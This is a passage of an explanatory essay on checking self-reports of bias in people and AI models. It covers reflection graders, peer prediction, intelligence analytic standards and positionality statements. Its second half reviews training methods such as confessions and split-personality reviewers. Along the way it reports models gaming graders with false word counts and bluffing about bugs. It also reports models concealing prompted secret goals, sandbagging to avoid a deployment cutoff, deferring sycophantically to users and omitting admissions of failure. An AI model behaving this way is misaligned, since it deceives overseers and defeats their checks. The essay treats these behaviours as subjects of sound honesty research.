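Many reflections describe what went wrong in a piece of work, and a single rerun may not show whether they are right. A grader with a record of the work can check a reflection against it rather than judge only the prose. Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) built such a grader in *RubricEM* while training a small model to search the web and write long research reports.

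After an attempt, the model reads the question and its own record of searches, notes and answer, and writes eight candidate reflections. Another model has already graded that attempt stage by stage, with reasons. The reflecting model never sees those grades, but the judge of the reflections does. It scores each reflection from 0 to 1 on three qualities:

- *Diagnostic accuracy* (weight 0.4): the reflection identifies the real strengths and weaknesses. It loses marks for inventing problems or missing a major failure that the graded record shows.
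- *Specificity* (weight 0.3): the advice is concrete. "Be more thorough" loses marks.
- *Scope and balance* (weight 0.3): the advice would also help with other questions, without repeating itself.

Under the instructions, a reflection on a failed attempt can score high if it finds the causes, and a generic reflection on a perfect attempt can score low. Invented faults and general disclaimers lose marks. This is a big improvement on rubrics that reward a student for sounding self-critical.

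Under these weights, a reflection with a completely wrong diagnosis could in principle score 0.6 by being specific and broad, while a correct but vague one would score 0.4. "Accurate" here also means agreeing with the first model's grades. Those grades could be wrong, even though they were fairly stable when the final answer was hidden (89.9 per cent of 2,045 judgements about earlier stages did not change).

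Training on these scores seems to have helped. In a controlled comparison over 600 training steps, adding reflections raised average performance on four research benchmarks. But the improvement doesn't show that the reflections identified the true causes, since sensible advice can help even when it rests on a wrong diagnosis.

To score a claim about bias, a grader would need a record that includes reruns of the task without the suspected influence. Suppose a model accepts a weak candidate after a manager's remark. The grader can see from the file that the model accepted the candidate, but not that the remark was the reason. If the record also showed that the model rejects the same candidate without the remark, the grader could check the model's diagnosis instead of assessing how plausible it sounds. It would then make sense to give a reflection no marks for specificity if it gets the cause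 wrong.

### Judgements that nobody can rerun

The doctor at the walk-in clinic can't repeat the decision, but other doctors can review the case. Researchers could randomly split these doctors into two groups and give them the same notes, with the patient's suggestion of a laxative removed from one group's copy. The group that sees the suggestion is necessary because doctors often disagree for other reasons.

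Suppose 30 per cent of the second doctors who don't see the suggestion would treat the patient differently from the first doctor, compared with 20 per cent of those who do. The suggestion then accounts for about 10 points of the disagreement. With 20 doctors in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The notes also reflect what the first doctor thought to ask. If the patient's idea stopped the first doctor from asking about numbness, the second doctors won't have that information either, even when nobody tells them about the laxative.

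The original doctor can still forecast that, say, 70 per cent of colleagues who read the notes without the patient's suggestion would make the same decision, and researchers can score that forecast. Because the forecast is about colleagues, it can't prove what happened in the doctor's own mind. But a doctor who repeatedly overestimates this percentage may be underestimating how much patients' suggestions influence their own decisions.

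Employers can also test a person's tendency over a group of similar cases. Suppose the manager's remark is hidden from a random half of the files a human recruiter screens, and the recruiter accepts 62 per cent of files with the remark and 50 per cent of those without. If the recruiter estimates the effect at 5 points, that estimate is 7 points too low. This test needs many files. With 100 in each half, the margin of error on the 12-point gap is about 14 points, and reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 750 in each half. Reruns need far fewer cases because each file serves as its own comparison.

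When there is no outcome to check at all, it may still be possible to reward honest answers. *Peer prediction* methods do this, as Zhang and colleagues note, by comparing people's answers with one another. The best known is the *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

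score for an answer = log(actual share / average predicted share)

The average is geometric, and people also earn points for accurate predictions. Suppose 30 per cent of recruiters say that a manager's remark swayed them, and every recruiter had predicted 20 per cent. With natural logarithms, a "yes" answer scores log(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and a "no" answer scores log(0.70/0.80), or −0.13.

The method works because people tend to treat their own view as evidence about what others think. A recruiter who was swayed will usually give a higher estimate of how many others were swayed than a recruiter who wasn't. People who actually hold a view should therefore expect it to be more common than people predict on average, so reporting it gives them the best expected score. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes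 a large group of people who reason consistently from shared background beliefs.

The method's main limit for bias reports is that it rewards sincerity rather than accuracy. The shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings were apparently sincere, so the method would not have corrected them. People can also agree because they share a false theory, as seems to have happened in the study of the job applicant. The method also needs many people to answer the same question, so it is better suited to estimating how common a bias is than to finding out what swayed one doctor on one evening.

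### Stating assumptions instead of influences

Intelligence analysts seldom get to repeat a judgement either. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, the US Congress required common standards for their work. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies.

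Under the standards, analysts should be aware of their assumptions and use techniques that "reveal and mitigate bias". The standards are more specific about what to write down. An analyst should state any assumption an argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong, and, where appropriate, list signs that would change the conclusion. Words for probability have fixed meanings. For example, "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent.

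The doctor could have written, "I am assuming that this is ordinary constipation. If I am wrong, he may need surgery. Numbness or trouble passing urine would change my mind." Later events can show whether the assumption was right, and a colleague can act on the warning signs at once. This note isn't a bias report, because it doesn't describe what influenced the doctor. Writing it therefore takes much less self-knowledge.

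ODNI uses a detailed scoring guide to check whether reports meet the standards. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) had postgraduate students use a version of the guide to rate reports about invented intelligence problems. Without training, the average ratings of three students had a reliability of 0.294, measured by the intraclass correlation. The reliability was 0.612 for other students who first practised for 45 minutes in small groups. The trained students' ratings also correlated more strongly with those of more experienced evaluators (0.614, compared with 0.293 without training).

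The improvement is less certain than it appears, because the second reliability estimate covers only ten reports and has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.89. The researchers had also picked the reports on which the first group disagreed most, so the disagreement would probably have shrunk somewhat on a second attempt anyway.

Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) ran a larger study, *Better Together*, in which 15 trained raters scored the same 64 reports. The reliability was 0.366 for a single rater, 0.608 for the average of three and 0.897 for the average of all 15. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters per report.

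Those raters complained about "box-ticking". One said the guide rewarded "just putting headings and separating information". Another pointed out that a report could get a fair mark for stating a probability with no explanation and a lower one for explaining it badly. That gives analysts a reason to say less. Testing only the biases a model reports creates a similar incentive to report fewer.

One criterion is called "Makes accurate judgments and assessments", but the raters applied it by marking judgements as unclear, conditioned or unconditioned, which describes how an analyst expressed them. Neither study tested whether highly rated reports were more often right. An agency could measure accuracy without rating the prose, by applying the Brier score to its analysts' stated probabilities once the outcomes are known.

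### Positionality statements

Some researchers add a *positionality statement* to their papers, describing how their background or beliefs may have affected the work. The University of Michigan's *Positionality Statements in Brief* reproduces several. In one, a researcher studying Black online spaces describes herself as an educated Black American woman and writes that "my positionality influenced this project to some extent". She adds that her familiarity with the community helped her interpret the texts.

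That explanation may be useful to readers, but as a bias report the statement has the same fault as a general disclaimer. "To some extent" doesn't give the direction or size of the bias, and no finding could prove it wrong.

*Positionality and Its Problems* argues that scholars should avoid positionality statements. It objects that these statements can't be credible, because the position that might bias the research also shapes the author's account of that position. It also argues that science reduces bias through open methods and competition between researchers, which don't require biographical details, and that disclosing those details undermines the norms that keep research impartial. *The Retreat to Positionality Statements* (2026) also questions the assumptions behind the practice.

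*Positionality statements in science* defends such statements while conceding that self-assessments will sometimes produce false positives and false negatives. It argues that reflecting openly on one's role exposes that role to the same scrutiny as other research material. Wonkhe's *positionality statements are relevant for all research* argues that the need for them may be greatest in quantitative work, where an assumption of neutrality can hide the researcher's part in producing the results.

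The credibility objection seems right about statements that readers have to take on trust. It is weaker against statements that somebody can test, since a test works however biased the author is. The defenders' argument is weaker when a statement is vague, because readers can only scrutinize a claim that is specific enough to be proved wrong.

Researchers could make a claim about their own bias that can be scored by predicting what others would find. A researcher who favours a policy might write, "I chose which cases to exclude, and I think there is a 40 per cent chance that a team opposed to the policy would find less than half the effect I did." A journal could then choose a few of its papers at random, give their data to such a team, and score the forecasts against the team's results.

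## What happens when models are rewarded for honest self-reports

Developers can also use a score for self-reports as a reward in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI tried this in 2025, and other groups have since trained models to admit mistakes, hidden goals and the influence of hints. The models usually report more accurately afterwards, but how much they improve depends on what they have to report and whether anyone can check it.

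### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that the company tried on a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking.

1. The model answers a request, and the usual graders score the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A new message asks the model for a *confession*, a separate report on that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions and goals, stated or implied, that the answer should have met. It says whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
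4. Another grader scores only the confession, for completeness and accuracy.
5. Training uses this score to reward the confession. The score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting that it cheated.

In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the counts were not right (the first sentence had 11 words). The labels could fool a grader that counts badly. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

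OpenAI then ran tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all responses, a total that includes responses with nothing to confess. The share of misbehaviour it failed to confess would be about 9 per cent if it misbehaved in half of its responses and 44 per cent if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news report on the work, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of 12 tests. The report also combines the results of five tests for *hallucination* (making things up).

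| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures are approximate, since they add up to only 95.3 per cent. They imply that the model confessed to about 93 per cent of its hallucinations, but also confessed in about 21 per cent of the responses that had none. If the screening model reported the manager's remark equally well, it would confess in about 15 of the 16 cases where the remark changed its decision and about 17 of the 84 where it did not, so more than half of its confessions would be false.

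OpenAI found that when models failed to confess, the cause was nearly always real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. This is reassuring if the worry is deception, but less so if the aim is to find biases, since a biased reasoner often hasn't noticed the bias.

### Better confessions and more honest ones

In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the untrained model already tended to say so or not raise the matter. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to say that it had failed an objective by misbehaving, whereas the untrained model more often wrote that it was unsure.

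This is an improvement, but not necessarily in honesty. A model that writes "I am not sure I met the word count" isn't lying. Training may have taught it to check its work more thoroughly, or to give a definite answer when the evidence is good. OpenAI's researchers also looked for deliberate omissions in confessions from before the training and found none, so there was apparently little dishonesty to remove.

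To show that the method makes a model more honest, researchers would have to start with a model that lies in its confessions. They would also have to show that the separate report matters. Researchers at Anthropic tried a similar channel, a marked block of text in which they trained the model only to be honest. It worked no better than training the model to be honest in its ordinary answers. Which explanation is right matters a great deal to anyone who hopes that confessions will still work on a model with something to hide, though an employer might not care as long as the reports are accurate.

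### Whether honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward

Barak and colleagues argue that a model that learns to fool the grader of its answers is unlikely to also learn to fool the grader of its confessions, because honesty is the "path of least resistance". Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests and cheating has a 50 per cent chance, so cheating earns more. A false denial might also fool the confession grader half the time, but a model that cheated can easily prove it by pointing to the code. An honest confession earns more than a false denial if it convinces the grader more than half the time.

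A test of this on the word-count task used a weak grader, which counted badly, to score both the answers and the confessions. During training, the answers fooled the grader more often, while the confessions became more accurate and eventually reported nearly all of the model's failures.

The result supports the argument for tasks like this one, where even a poor grader can check a single sentence once the model points it out. It is weaker evidence that the confession reward caused the improvement, because the researchers did not repeat the training without that reward, and a model may get better at describing a trick just by learning it.

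More generally, let *a* be the chance that the grader rewards a true admission and *d* the chance that it rewards a false denial. The model does better by admitting a fault only if *a* is greater than *d*. For the manager's remark, *a* could easily be smaller than *d*. A grader who reads only the file and the confession can't tell which of the 62 acceptances the remark caused. Since 48 of them would have happened anyway, the best guess about each one is that the remark made no difference. A grader who follows that guess will reward every denial and no admissions, so training will teach the model to deny the remark's influence.

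Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards of this kind, though not confessions. They showed small models Python functions and asked whether each was correct. The answer "correct" always earned a fixed reward, *b*, because tests can't prove that a program has no bugs. The answer "buggy" earned a different reward, *r*, but only if the model supplied an input that made the function fail. If the model finds such an input with probability *p*, reporting a bug earns *p* × *r* on average, so it should beat bluffing when:

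*p* × *r* / *b* > 1

Before this training, one of the models found a valid input in 73.5 per cent of its attempts on buggy programs, so a proven bug had to earn about 1.4 times the reward of a bluff. The prediction held up well across seven setups, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. Honesty never collapsed in runs with a ratio above 1, but it usually did in runs below 1 unless the model improved quickly enough at proving its claims.

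Increasing the reward for honest reports also helps only up to a point. When the ratio was 3, the two code models labeled about half of the *correct* programs as buggy. A developer who rewards admissions of bias too heavily might similarly train a model to report biases it doesn't have.

Models can also learn to withhold information they still have. In one of the logic tasks, the researchers trained a probe to read the right answer from a model's activations. The probe still worked after the model had learned to bluff during training.

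Developers can use OpenAI's method on any task because the confession grader does not need access to the ground truth. This advantage does not extend to bias, because the grader needs the results of reruns before it can apply a proper scoring rule.

### From factual mistakes to hidden goals

Developers can't write training examples for every fault a model might have, so they need honesty about some faults to carry over to others. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) found that it sometimes carries over to very different faults. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to imitate 770 examples instead of using rewards. The examples came from 385 school-level questions, each answered once correctly and once falsely. In each example, a user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. The training covered both the answers and the replies, so GPT-4.1 learned to make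 mistakes as well as admit them.

The researchers then gave the model tasks with a secret goal. In one, it tutored a user while trying to get the user to follow a suspicious link, under instructions never to reveal this. When the researchers asked a multiple-choice question about hidden goals, the original model always denied having one. The trained model almost always admitted having one, and almost never claimed to have one when it didn't. Follow-up questions drew out between 28 and 100 per cent of the goal's details, depending on the task.

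Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers trained the model only on the admissions, without teaching it to make the mistakes. The original GPT-4.1 already judged such answers correctly 99 per cent of the time, so there was little to correct. This fits the doubt about OpenAI's study, since training a model to be honest where it already is may teach it very little.

The other variation used very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training the model to call its wrong answers false removed most of the benefit, while training it to call them true, as it apparently believed, restored much of it. Honesty seems to generalize when the model reports what it believes, even if it is mistaken.

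Reruns show which biases influenced a decision, including any the model has no information about. If developers train a model to report biases it has no information about, they may teach it to write whatever the labels require instead of reporting the information it has.

The secret goals were also unusually easy to report because they were written in the prompt. Part of the effect may have come from the model becoming less obedient to system instructions. After training, it followed them over conflicting user requests 61 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent.

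Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) address bias more directly in *Split Personality Training*. They trained a small add-on to review a model's responses and switched it on only after the model had answered, so it could not change the answers. They tested it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to follow invented biases, such as mentioning countries' populations for no reason, and to deny doing so.

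| Reviewer | Biased responses detected | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| The biased model without the add-on | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The biased model with the add-on | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The add-on often named the exact bias, which an outsider could hardly have guessed. But the ordinary model had no training as a reviewer, so inside knowledge does not explain the whole gap between the two. The reviews often cited a made-up Oxford study connected with the invented biases. The model had apparently learned a description of its biases and could recall it, whereas most real biases come without one.

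With the add-on, models also admitted to most kinds of misbehaviour it had not been trained on, but it detected invented statistics poorly unless its training had included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may not represent a made-up figure as false when it writes it, so it may have nothing to admit.

### Training models to report what changed an answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to show in their reasoning what influenced their answers. They ran a model on a question with and without a cue, such as a claim that a professor favours one option. A second model read the chain of thought and predicted what the first would answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning, either to say how the cue had influenced its answer or to remove a false claim that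 it had. Training then favoured reasoning that led to correct predictions.

On one set of logic questions, the second model could detect 87 per cent of influenced answers, up from 12 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. At those rates, a reader of the screening model's reasoning would detect about 14 of the 16 changed decisions and wrongly flag at most 3 of the other 84. On general-knowledge questions, a score that combines detection with avoiding false alarms rose by about 35 points.

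The training made the reasoning more open without making the answers less biased. In one case, a woman had eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the user thought this was no big deal. The trained model reasoned that eating it was wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and sided with the user. Before training, the model gave the same verdict without citing the user's opinion as a reason.

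The improvement carried over to new cues of a similar kind, but not much further. Cues against an option remained hard to detect. The combined score for these rose only from 53 to 57, compared with 34 to 72 for cues in favour of one. Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least". This training raised the second model's accuracy by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from more consistent answers rather than better explanations. Training on planted cues did not help with ordinary questions, or vice versa.

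Rewriting the reasoning also worked better than reward alone. The combined score on unfamiliar cues was 81 with rewriting, but levelled off at about 67 with reward alone. The average chain of thought grew from 137 to 187 words with reward alone.

Models can also learn to answer a direct question about a cue. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, put hints such as "Hint: A" into multiple-choice questions and trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to say whether and how the original model's answer would change without the hint. The trained copy was completely right 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same examples and 8.9 per cent for the untrained Qwen3-8B.

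This looks like privileged access, although Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage for the same two models on more varied behaviour. Some of the advantage might come from similarity between the explaining model and the model it explains. In another test by Li, Guo and colleagues, models learned to describe what kinds of text activated particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. The older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 and Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2, so a similar model could describe the features as well as the model itself could. The researchers also warn that in high-stakes uses, people should always check such reports with more rigorous methods.

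### Whether reports survive further training

The trained copy of Qwen3-8B described the original model, but training a model to explain its behaviour can change that behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, models' reports reflected these changes even though the explanations used in training described their earlier behaviour. The training penalised the models for changing their answers. Where Qwen3-8B's answers changed anyway and the old explanations no longer fitted, its reports matched its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for verdicts on personal disputes and 63 per cent for refusals of requests.

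Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more, and its reports fitted the old behaviour better than the new. The training examples apparently have to stay fairly close to what the model currently does. When the researchers deliberately made some explanations wrong, the reports still matched the model's current behaviour if at least 70 per cent of the explanations were right, but not if only 60 per cent were. Explanations of Llama's behaviour also worked, though accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent. Those explanations agreed with Qwen's only 53 per cent of the time, so the 70 per cent threshold may apply only to random errors.

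This is encouraging for developers, who could keep using old examples as they train a model further. But each model learned to report on only one type of cue, and the study doesn't show whether its reports would stay accurate as a bias of another type changed.

A model's habit of reporting its failures can also fade. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, started with a small model that often admitted when it had failed an arithmetic puzzle. They trained it 20 separate times, rewarding it only for solving puzzles. The final versions had similar success rates, between 34 and 49 per cent, but admitted between 26 and 90 per cent of their failures.

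Small random differences in training were enough to change how often a model admitted its failures. The researchers saved one model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, changing only the randomness in its later attempts. The ten models admitted between 11 and 88 per cent of failures. Larger models varied too, though some other model families varied much less.

Telling the model that its answer was wrong did not make it admit failure more consistently, while supplying the opening words of an admission had a larger effect. Not knowing about the failure therefore did not seem to be the main problem, since a model can have evidence that it failed and still not report it.

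Rewarding admissions can make them more frequent only while the model still makes some, because reinforcement learning can't reward an output that never appears. Feng and colleagues had more success penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on puzzles it failed. This cut the spread between versions by more than half, although the small models solved fewer puzzles.

The variation is also a reason for caution about the other studies. Dietz and colleagues trained each version of their add-on only once, and a second run might have produced a noticeably better or worse reviewer. A developer who trains a model to report its biases should test the reports again after any further training.

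### Reporting a broken rule and reporting a bias

OpenAI's confessions mostly concern broken rules, which both the model and a grader can check by comparing the answer with the instruction. A bias report is a claim about what caused the answer, and the answer alone doesn't contain the evidence for that. The problem remains even when the employer has a rule to screen by qualifications, because to report whether it followed the rule, the model would have to know whether the remark changed its decision.

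One of Barak and colleagues' tests shows that a model can admit what it did without saying why. The test measured *sandbagging*, in which a model does badly on purpose. Here, the reason to do so was a rule that developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50 per cent. Confessions seemed to get worse on this test after training. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

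They also tested whether confessions help a monitor detect the influence of a hint or a bias. In many cases, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some. This is the most direct evidence on whether the method carries over to bias, and it is mostly discouraging. However, the comparison is preliminary, and the confession prompt was about compliance, not influences. As Barak and colleagues point out, a model that answers honestly when asked about a fault may still not mention one it wasn't asked about.

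Training models to report what caused their answers works better, at least for planted cues, but the limited transfer in Hase and Potts's study suggests that it may not work for biases nobody has thought to plant. Karvonen and colleagues' training had a similar weakness, since one of their models cited a user's opinion almost as often when the opinion hadn't affected its answer as when it had.

Researchers could test this on the hiring task by training a model to report the effects of some cues, such as managers' remarks and applicants' hobbies, using reruns as the standard. They could then search automatically for biases the training did not cover, such as the preference for stronger Spanish, and see whether the model reports them more accurately than a similar model trained on the same examples.
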